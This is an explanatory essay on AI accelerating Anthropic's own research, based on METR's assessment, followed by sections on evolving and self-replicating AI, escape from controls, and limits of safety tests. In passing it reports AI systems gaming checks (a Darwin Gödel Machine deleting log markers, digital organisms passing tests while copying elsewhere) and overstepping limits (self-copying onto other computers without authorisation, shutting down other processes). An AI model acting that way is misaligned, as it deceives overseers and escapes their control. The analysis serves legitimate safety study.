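
METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good those models were, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean the speed-up looks too large. For example, if Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier gain was nearer 14 points a year, the same 19 points give a ratio of about 1.4.

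The result also depends heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, Mowshowitz explains, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its Claude Mythos model and otherwise progressed at its old pace.

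A single jump in capability can look like a lasting increase in pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, brought more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months, a gain of at least six months. If progress had continued at the old pace for the other ten months of the year, the year would show 18 months of progress, or 1.5 times the usual rate, and the next year would return to normal. The three unreleased models make a one-time jump much less likely because they kept up the fast pace after Mythos. But three models are a small sample, and one disappointing successor could change the trend again.

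Counting more models can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* draws a straight line between one record score and the next, so that a company does not appear to speed up just because it releases models more often. Adding unreleased models to one end of a series can create the same distortion.

METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, so these tests can no longer separate a good model from a better one.

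### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR did not expect to find a large acceleration. It reasoned in its report that AI research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so progress should speed up only if some input grows remarkably fast. The most obvious input was computing power for training, but the data showed that Anthropic had not been adding it fast enough to explain the change. The natural remaining candidate was AI labour, which the company was using far more than before.

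This argument works by elimination, so it depends on the list of possible causes being complete. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A good idea about training can speed up a company for a year without any help from AI. Epoch AI has linked an earlier acceleration across the field to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People developed that technique, and it raised scores sharply. It cannot easily explain Anthropic's speed-up, because reasoning models were already common during the period METR uses for comparison, but a newer technique of the same kind could.

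The 80% figure applies only to the increase in the rate of progress. If that rate has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI added 0.8, and Anthropic would be improving its models at a rate of about 1.2 without that contribution. METR's range for the increase runs from 0.3 to 2, so AI's contribution could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.6. That is a difference of almost seven times, even if the 80% figure is correct.

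Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly as an assistant. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. According to an Associated Press report on the assessment, carried by KSL, the researchers also described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. A doubling of the pace with people still in charge of the main steps means that a company can accelerate a good deal before anything resembling an autonomous AI researcher exists.

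The faster pace does not show that Anthropic has passed the self-sustaining point. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and considers further acceleration a significant risk, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. KSL says the researchers found no bottlenecks, which is a stronger claim than METR's own. Mowshowitz goes much further and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that the work AI can't yet do will be as easy to automate as the work it already does.

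### Why METR discounts the staff's own estimates

The most dramatic numbers in the assessment came from informal polls of Anthropic staff on the messaging service Slack. Those who worked with the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of its reasons: people answered with little effort, and an individual's gain is not the company's. The second reason is enough to reconcile a factor of 12 with a factor of 2. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the rest, the time needed falls to

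0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was, so the whole job gets done about twice as fast. The 45% might consist of waiting for experiments, deciding which result to believe and agreeing with colleagues on what to try next. A researcher who thinks mainly of the tasks that AI has transformed could honestly report a factor of 12.

People may also use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who has an agent produce 12 charts in the time one used to take is 12 times as productive at making charts, but the 11 extra charts may be worth very little. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's survey for an earlier risk report that May, objecting to its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. METR also noted from its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

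An experiment would be better than a poll. METR has run experiments in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, but the method is breaking down as AI improves. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the study was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help greatly. It was probably also missing the most active users of AI. Developers who expect a task to take an hour with AI and a day without it have good reason to keep it out of a study that might make them do it without AI. AI matters less for the remaining tasks, so the measured gain is probably a lower bound. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

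Code output is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared programs that a company runs. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code without accounting for its quality.

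Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies anyway. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried, if each line is as good and as concise as before. His colleagues at METR disagree about the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. A simple formula shows what the disagreement can turn on:

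research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the weight of code in research. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third and 2.8 if s is one half. But if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and the factors fall to 1.6 and 2. Nobody has published a measurement of s or of how much longer AI-written code is than human-written code.

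### How the estimate rose during 2026

Anthropic had published its own estimates before METR did, some of them in system cards, documents in which a company describes how it tested a new model.

| Source | Estimated pace compared with the past |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Faster, by less than a factor of 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
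| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |

Most of the rise over the few weeks covered by the last three rows does not necessarily reflect any change in Anthropic's research. METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it added data from new, unreleased models. "At least 1.5" is also consistent with 1.9. The August figures are based partly on leading indicators (early signs such as gains in training efficiency) and may not be comparable with index scores at all.

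*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which differ more in wording than in numbers. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean about 1.5 times as fast. Its central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below 2 times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

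In October, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in progress until after it had occurred. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a week later the company amended the document to say that this had already happened. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research that produced the models is over. An acceleration can therefore go unnoticed for a while even inside the company because of ordinary delays in measurement, without any mutation or hidden ability.

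Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis of its pace within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic also mentioned plans to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy, based on what it expects from future models. But when Zinner wrote on 12 November, the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was still the August risk report.

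### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the main kinds removed were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to the figures needed to estimate whether AI-made improvement sustains itself.

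METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that they depend on unpublished evidence. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. But publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment.

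McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This argument has some force, because methods spread between companies and a rival that learned exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would probably try it.

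The argument for withholding information is more convincing for methods than for totals. A competitor who saw how fast Anthropic's algorithms improve each year might learn what is possible, but not how to do it. Commercial secrecy and public safety both favour withholding, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Mowshowitz praises the company for allowing the study at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full report.

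METR is independent of Anthropic, but with limits. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The result would have been useful because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was publicly calling on the industry to slow down at the time.

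### What companies report about automated research

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A program can measure this share fairly reliably, but the share shows only who typed the code. In the same document, Anthropic describes engineers who direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code themselves. Code counts as Claude's even if a person decided what it should do, rejected earlier versions and corrected the final one.

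In September Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each task Claude had led, so Claude's role was judged by the same system. The figure could be too high because the models overrated Claude's part, or because the records may show Claude's steps in more detail than a conversation in which two people decided what to do. But if the models rated the work the same way throughout, the increase since February is more informative than the 26% figure itself.

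Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that automation could plausibly be nearly complete by the end of that year. Progress will be slower than he forecasts if AI has started with the easiest work, as the robot in Cunningham and Shetty's model starts with the apples that are easiest to reach.

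OpenAI uses a different measure. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. These tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is making "strong progress".

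These milestones describe different parts of the work, so they are not comparable. A company could truthfully report that AI writes 80% of its code, leads 26% of its research and makes no major advance by itself. None of these figures measures how quickly research speeds up, so METR's index scores add information that the company figures lack.

The experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, apparently run by Kirgis and colleagues, is a rare test from outside the AI companies. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating the test on one of the papers with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the strongest models inside Anthropic by October were newer. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR: AI greatly speeds up carrying out research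 but still needs people for the parts that matter most.

### What people still understand

People at these companies still set the goals. OpenAI says this explicitly about its research priorities, and METR's interviews suggest the same is true at Anthropic. This is only partly reassuring, because people can set a goal without knowing much about how someone else reaches it.

No published figure measures how much of the new code people have read. Suppose engineers used to read every line before merging it. If they now merge eight times as much code and spend the same time reading at the same speed, they read one line in eight. If they double the time, they read one in four. Reading everything would take eight times as long, which would use up much of the time that AI saves. This rough estimate, inferred from the growth in code, supports Thomas Cao's worry about rubber-stamping, though companies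 may soften the effect by reading the critical parts and skimming the rest.

Human review can lapse even in research about this problem. Kwa discloses that Claude checked the mathematics behind his estimate of how much models help, and that no second person did. This is not improper, and the check may well have been good, but readers must trust a model's review of the calculation.

Automation mainly threatens developers' knowledge of how a system came about. A person who wrote a training program by hand knew why each step was there. If an agent wrote it, the person may know only its purpose and test results. Companies can in principle recover the missing knowledge, because the code and the agents' logs still exist, but someone needs the time and a reason to look. Automation makes little difference to whether anyone can explain the weights of a finished model, since nobody could do that fully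 even when people wrote all the code.

Engineers can also use AI to inspect code, and may learn more from a model that explains an unfamiliar program or flags an odd edit than from an hour of unaided reading. Whether people understand more or less therefore depends on how they use the time they save. METR has not published any measurements of this, and it would be harder to measure than benchmark scores.

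According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility" into processes that could become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. It plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything".

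## The comparison with natural selection: bred AI and AI that reproduces by itself

People at AI companies still decide which models to keep, copy and build on, much as a farmer decides which cows to breed. A few biologists and philosophers have asked how long this will last, and what would happen if AI systems began to reproduce without permission.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made an early case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace his argument to three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: members of a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit those differences. When all three hold, natural selection follows, whether the population consists of finches or computer programs.

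Hendrycks argued that AI meets the conditions for natural selection because many AI systems exist, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expected competition to favour selfish and domineering systems. Altruism evolves in nature only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between animals that can return a favour, and he thought these were unlikely to hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

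### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They use the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such AI may soon emerge from current trends.

They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people choose the score and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems compete in an open environment where nobody sets a score, and whatever spreads and persists becomes common. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Many of their current examples fit the breeder scenario. Promptbreeder evolves the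 instructions given to a language model, and AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from simple mathematical operations and rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning.

AI could also evolve faster than living things. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong arms he got from his work, but an AI system could store what it has learned in its notes or weights, and every copy would start with it. It could also take useful code from elsewhere, as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, stresses that such systems could improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. The rarity of useful mutations would then offer little protection.

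The three authors argue that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria did far more damage billions of years ago, when the oxygen they gave off made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated. These examples show that a replicator can do harm without being clever, but not that a simple AI would do so soon, since rabies owes its abilities to a very long history of selection in animals.

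Outside biologists disagree about how much of this is new. Rob Brooks writes in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, because models vary and people copy them and reuse the better ones. He is less convinced that AI is a "major transition", Szathmáry's term for rare events such as the change from single-celled to many-celled life. AI's growing complexity and teams of cooperating agents resemble such a transition, but ordinary evolution produces similar changes on a smaller scale.

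### What happened in Tierra

The strongest evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and placed it in the computer's memory. The program measured its own length, claimed a free stretch of memory, and copied its instructions there. Random errors occasionally changed an instruction. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Ray set no tasks and gave no rewards, so a program became common only by making copies faster than the system deleted them.

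Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. One had just 45 instructions and had lost the part that does the copying. Programs could run a neighbour's code but not write into its memory, so the parasite used the copying instructions of a nearby host. It had little more than half as much to copy as its host, so it reproduced faster as long as there were hosts nearby. According to The Brighter Side of News, hosts then evolved resistance, and "hyperparasites" evolved in turn. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats later invaded them.

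Nobody designed the parasites, but Ray's rules made them possible by letting programs run one another's code. In Avida's basic set-up, each program has its own protected memory, so other programs cannot run its code. Designers therefore have some influence over which kinds of cheating can evolve.

Tierra is good evidence about what happens once selfish copying is under way, but weak evidence about how close today's AI is to that stage. Ray supplied a program that could already copy itself and a programming language designed to tolerate mutation, and his programs could not run outside the simulated computer.

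### How control can select for escape

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the drugs kill the more vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to reproduce. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a similar risk with AI, warning that unless controls on its reproduction are perfect, they will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape them.

Suppose each rogue program makes 20 copies of itself between two security sweeps and then stops working. A sweep removes 99% of ordinary copies, so each program leaves 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 successors, and the population dies out. A variant that hides a little better loses only 90% of its copies. It leaves 20 × 0.1 = 2 successors, so its population doubles with every sweep and reaches about a thousand after ten. Hiding better is an advantage only because of the sweeps.

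The three authors conclude that people must keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI. The example suggests a less demanding standard. If the sweeps came four times as often, each program would make only five copies between sweeps, and the better-hidden variant would also die out, because it would leave only 0.5 successors. Defenders have to keep every variant that actually arises below one successor, which is hard but can be possible without perfect control. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but it is the only infectious human disease they have eradicated.

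The proposed controls apply to each part of the evolutionary process. To limit replication, a person would have to approve any attempt by an AI system to deploy or host itself. To limit inheritance, developers would record the origin of each model variant and review merged models and adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights. Routine tests for deception would put deceptive variants at a disadvantage. The Brighter Side of News also lists licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

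These measures need a way to identify the systems they apply to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole agent system around a model, not just the model's abilities. Central control also comes too late for open-weight models. Their developers have published the weights, so anyone with a copy can change it and pass it on, and nobody can recall it.

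### Why it may be closer to domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think those conditions are too easy to meet to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully members are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Lenski's bacteria are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while competing empires are a marginal one because an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense but does not clearly have offspring.

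AI is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. In animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, copying typically introduces no more than one mutation per ten billion letters of DNA, and these rare errors supply new variation. Computers can usually copy a file without errors, so the differences between AI systems must come from another source, usually a developer's deliberate changes. AI also changes in large steps, and its lineages mix because developers borrow one another's improvements.

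Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens when improvements pass so freely between lineages. The PNAS paper draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact and lists borrowing among the things that would speed up evolution. Bacteria are evidence for the PNAS paper's view, because resistance genes spread faster by crossing between lineages. A useful gene then spreads without the rest of the organism, and a useful piece of code could spread in the same way.

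Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. The more that intelligent planning directs the changes, the less Darwinian the process is. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders have often favoured docility. If people decide which animals win, fierce competition does not by itself make the animals fierce.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that companies, regulators and customers push AI to be obedient and helpful, sometimes to the point of flattery.

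A less Darwinian process is not always safer, though. Boudry and Friederich apply their point to self-improving AI as well as to human engineers, but an AI system that planned its own changes in order to spread would give people no more control than blind selection does.

### Does selection for ability weaken control?

The PNAS paper argues that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people stay in charge because they have more of it. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control.

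The disagreement is about a correlation. Suppose that developers make many variants of a model and keep the tenth with the best test scores. If scores and controllability both follow bell curves, the variants they keep differ from the average in controllability by about

1.75 × ρ standard deviations

where ρ is the correlation between the two traits. With ρ = −0.3, controllability falls by about half a standard deviation, and further rounds can lower it again. With ρ = 0, as in the chess example, it stays the same. Neither side offers a measured value.

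Chess computers are a poor guide to that value, because a program that can only choose chess moves has no way to resist its owner. Boudry's better evidence is Will Rinehart's claim that newer language models score better on alignment tests. Companies select for good behaviour as well as ability, which can offset a negative correlation to the extent that their tests detect bad behaviour. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, which fits both views.

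### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections in 2026, with the authors' reply. Much of the dispute concerns open-weight models, which thousands of users and companies can modify. The authors had written that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because some of these people will select models that grab attention, evade filters or are good at attacking computers. Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding, and that medieval dog breeds also arose without a central programme. He adds that varied aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type.

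He is right that a criminal who breeds an AI for attacks is not practicing blind selection. But such a person could release a self-copying system on purpose, which he also considers plausible. Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can make organisms less fit for the wild, but that many have returned to it.

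The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that language models only appear to deceive, because their future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes them. In his earlier essay he adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers fitness. But retraining works only against deception that a company notices. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his tests while copying themselves quickly elsewhere. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or training, and that this leverage could help a system gain the ability to replicate.

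They also point out in their reply that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find even with careful breeding. Boudry largely concedes this, but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because every copy of a model has the same faults from the start, whereas a dog can pass a fault only to its descendants.

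Boudry also criticized a line in the original paper that asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". He argued that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with an immense history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. According to the reply, the line meant that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

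The paper argues for regulating before the evidence is complete, on the precautionary principle. Boudry objects that this principle counts the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it, and blames it for needless deaths from coal pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He allows that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. In practice, the two sides differ little. Both agree that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how near that danger is.

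### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate skills that self-replication would require, such as obtaining computing power. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Success at the whole task is much rarer because every step has to succeed. If there were four independent steps, a 60% success rate on each would give a 13% chance of completing all four, and a 5% rate would give a chance of about six in a million.

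Chinese researchers tested whether whole AI systems could copy themselves. One built on a Meta model with 70 billion weights created a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one built on an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights did so in 90%. The systems often shut down other processes that got in the way, according to AIwire (2025), which reported the work before peer review. The researchers said their findings did not necessarily indicate an existential threat.

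Müller and colleagues cite two newer papers. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, from 2026, AI systems exploited security holes in other computers and copied themselves there without authorisation. During 2026, AI companies also disclosed that their own agents had got into outside organisations' computer systems.

The original PNAS paper said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, while the reply says that current systems have achieved self-replication. The two statements are compatible if "full" means that the copies can also keep themselves running. A copy in a laboratory runs on a computer that somebody else pays for and maintains. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find suitable machines, keep access to them and go unnoticed.

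A model's size makes it harder for an AI to copy itself. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and needs far more powerful hardware than most people own. An agent could copy only its scaffold and keep using a company's model over the internet, but the company could cut off its access. Both obstacles shrink as small models become more capable.

### What computer worms can teach

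Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, have spread without intelligence for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm got into thousands of computers and slowed many to a halt by infecting them again and again. In 2003 the Slammer worm reached about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It was 376 bytes long, a few hundred million times smaller than the 70-billion-weight model.

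Boudry finds this record reassuring. Attackers gain a temporary advantage, defenders catch up, and the contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. He expects the same with feral AI, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

Both comparisons have limits. On the attackers' side, people did most of the adapting, at human speed. Some computer viruses alter their own code, but usually only to disguise it, so improvements do not build up from copy to copy. A parasite is restrained only because it needs its hosts and would die if it killed them all. AI now depends on people for electricity and chips. If that changed, a closer comparison might be human hunters driving large animals to extinction, an exception Boudry himself mentions. He answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people.

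### Copying with inherited variation

Natural selection needs copies that differ in ways their own copies inherit. The known cases each lack some part of what the ecosystem scenario requires:

| Case | What makes the copies | Source of inherited differences | What decides which variants last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The programs themselves, in a simulated computer | Random errors | Competition for memory and running time |
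| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers' program | Edits by a language model | Mostly coding scores |
| Most computer worms | The worms themselves, in the outside world | None | No inherited differences to select |
| Chinese copying tests | The AI system, on the researchers' computers | None in the weights | The researchers run and end the test |

Researchers can easily produce inherited variation in a laboratory. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for example, evolved the prompts of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Computer worms commonly copy themselves independently. None of the cases above combines inherited variation with independent copying outside a laboratory, so they support Boudry's judgement that AI has not yet gone feral.

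They give less support to the idea that it would need millions of generations to become harmful. An AI system that copied its weights perfectly would produce identical copies, but many agents also keep notes, tools and instructions that they change as they work. If such an agent copied these too, each copy would learn different things and pass them on. In the experiments on misevolution, an agent's own notes could weaken its safety training within three rounds, without any competition between copies. What agents mainly lack, therefore, is the ability to find, keep and pay for computers without a person's help. If they gained it, variation would probably follow soon after.

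## Tests and thresholds: can a dangerous change be caught?

The safest way to accept a change to an AI system would be to prove first that it does no harm. The Gödel machine, the theoretical AI that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after, accepts changes only on proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

### What proof can do

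The Gödel machine runs one program that works on its task alongside another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its surroundings and the score it should maximise. The machine rewrites itself only when the search finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now will bring a higher expected score than keeping the old code and continuing to search. It can also replace the proof-searching program if that program first proves that the replacement is worthwhile.

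Nobody can build a useful version. Its axioms would have to describe the internet, or a company's customers, precisely enough to support proofs about them. Nobody knows how to prove that an edit to billions of weights will improve a model's medical advice, and trying proofs one by one would take far too long. Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to skip some good changes.

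A proof that a change raises a system's score shows that the change is safe only if the score measures safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check for invented results by deleting the log markers. If a Gödel machine had used that check as its score, it might have correctly proved that deleting the markers would raise its score.

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has it. People sometimes cite this theorem as showing that nobody can verify AI. The proof for file deletion starts with any program Q that leaves files alone, and a new program that runs Q and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when Q finishes, so a perfect checker for file deletion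 could tell whether any such Q ever finishes. Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general.

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong. It allows one that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know", and a developer can reject every change that gets this answer. Engineers can also write software in a style that makes proof easier. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification.

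A language model also does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, so one could in principle check its next word for every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 words. The main obstacles to proving a model safe are its size and the lack of a precise definition of "dangerous", and Rice's theorem matters much less.

### Checks that sometimes err

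In practice developers rely on tests, and tests make mistakes. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 1% of dangerous changes. It will probably catch any particular one, but after 100 dangerous proposals the chance that at least one got through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The risk stays bounded if the test becomes stricter fast enough. If its error on the nth dangerous proposal is 0.01/n², the chance of any failure is at most

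0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64%

so it stays under 1.7% however many proposals follow. By the hundredth proposal, though, the test may wrongly pass only one dangerous change in a million, and a test that strict will also reject many good changes.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can keep improving forever under such a test. He requires the test's error rates to have a finite sum over all steps, which limits the risk, and the shares of safe changes it accepts to have an infinite sum, so that improvement can continue. He proves that a test that sorts changes by measured features cannot meet both conditions if its error rate at step n falls like 1/n^p for any p greater than 1 (such as 1/n²) and the features of safe and dangerous changes overlap.

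Suppose the test gives each change a safety score, and the scores of safe and dangerous changes each follow a bell curve, with safe changes scoring one standard deviation higher on average.

| Step | Dangerous changes wrongly passed | Safe changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

A system that proposed one safe change at every step would expect to get fewer than one of them accepted in its whole future.

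Scrivens also calculates a limit for a finite number of steps. If the error rates are allowed to add up to 1 over a million steps, a test with the same gap of one standard deviation can accept about 87 safe changes. A method based on proof can accept about 500,000, assuming the prover can verify half of all safe changes. With a gap of five standard deviations, the test would accept about 600,000. The result therefore applies mostly to weak tests, although Scrivens reports gaps below 0.1 in three systems he measured.

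The theorem has other assumptions that real development may not meet. Its basic form assumes that the mix of safe and dangerous changes stays the same, but real testers learn from failures and real systems change what they propose. The theorem also has an exception when the error falls more slowly, for instance like 1/(n ln² n). The total is still finite, but the best possible test might meet both conditions.

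Proof avoids the limit because it never passes a dangerous change. Scrivens starts from weights known to be safe, with some margin m before behaviour becomes unsafe. If behaviour moves at most L times as far as the weights do, any change smaller than m/L is safe. He tried this on GPT-2 with a small add-on of 147,456 adjustable numbers, and the method accepted 35% of safe changes. The guarantee at that size depends on an estimate of L, which he could avoid only for add-ons of up to 17,408 numbers. The method also requires a way to measure danger as a distance, and nobody has one for deception.

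The paper is a single-author preprint and seems to have no published peer review or rebuttal. Scrivens says that the mathematics of each step is standard and that his contribution is how he frames the problem. The paper makes a good case against relying on one fixed test forever, but a much weaker one about what AI companies can achieve over the next few years.

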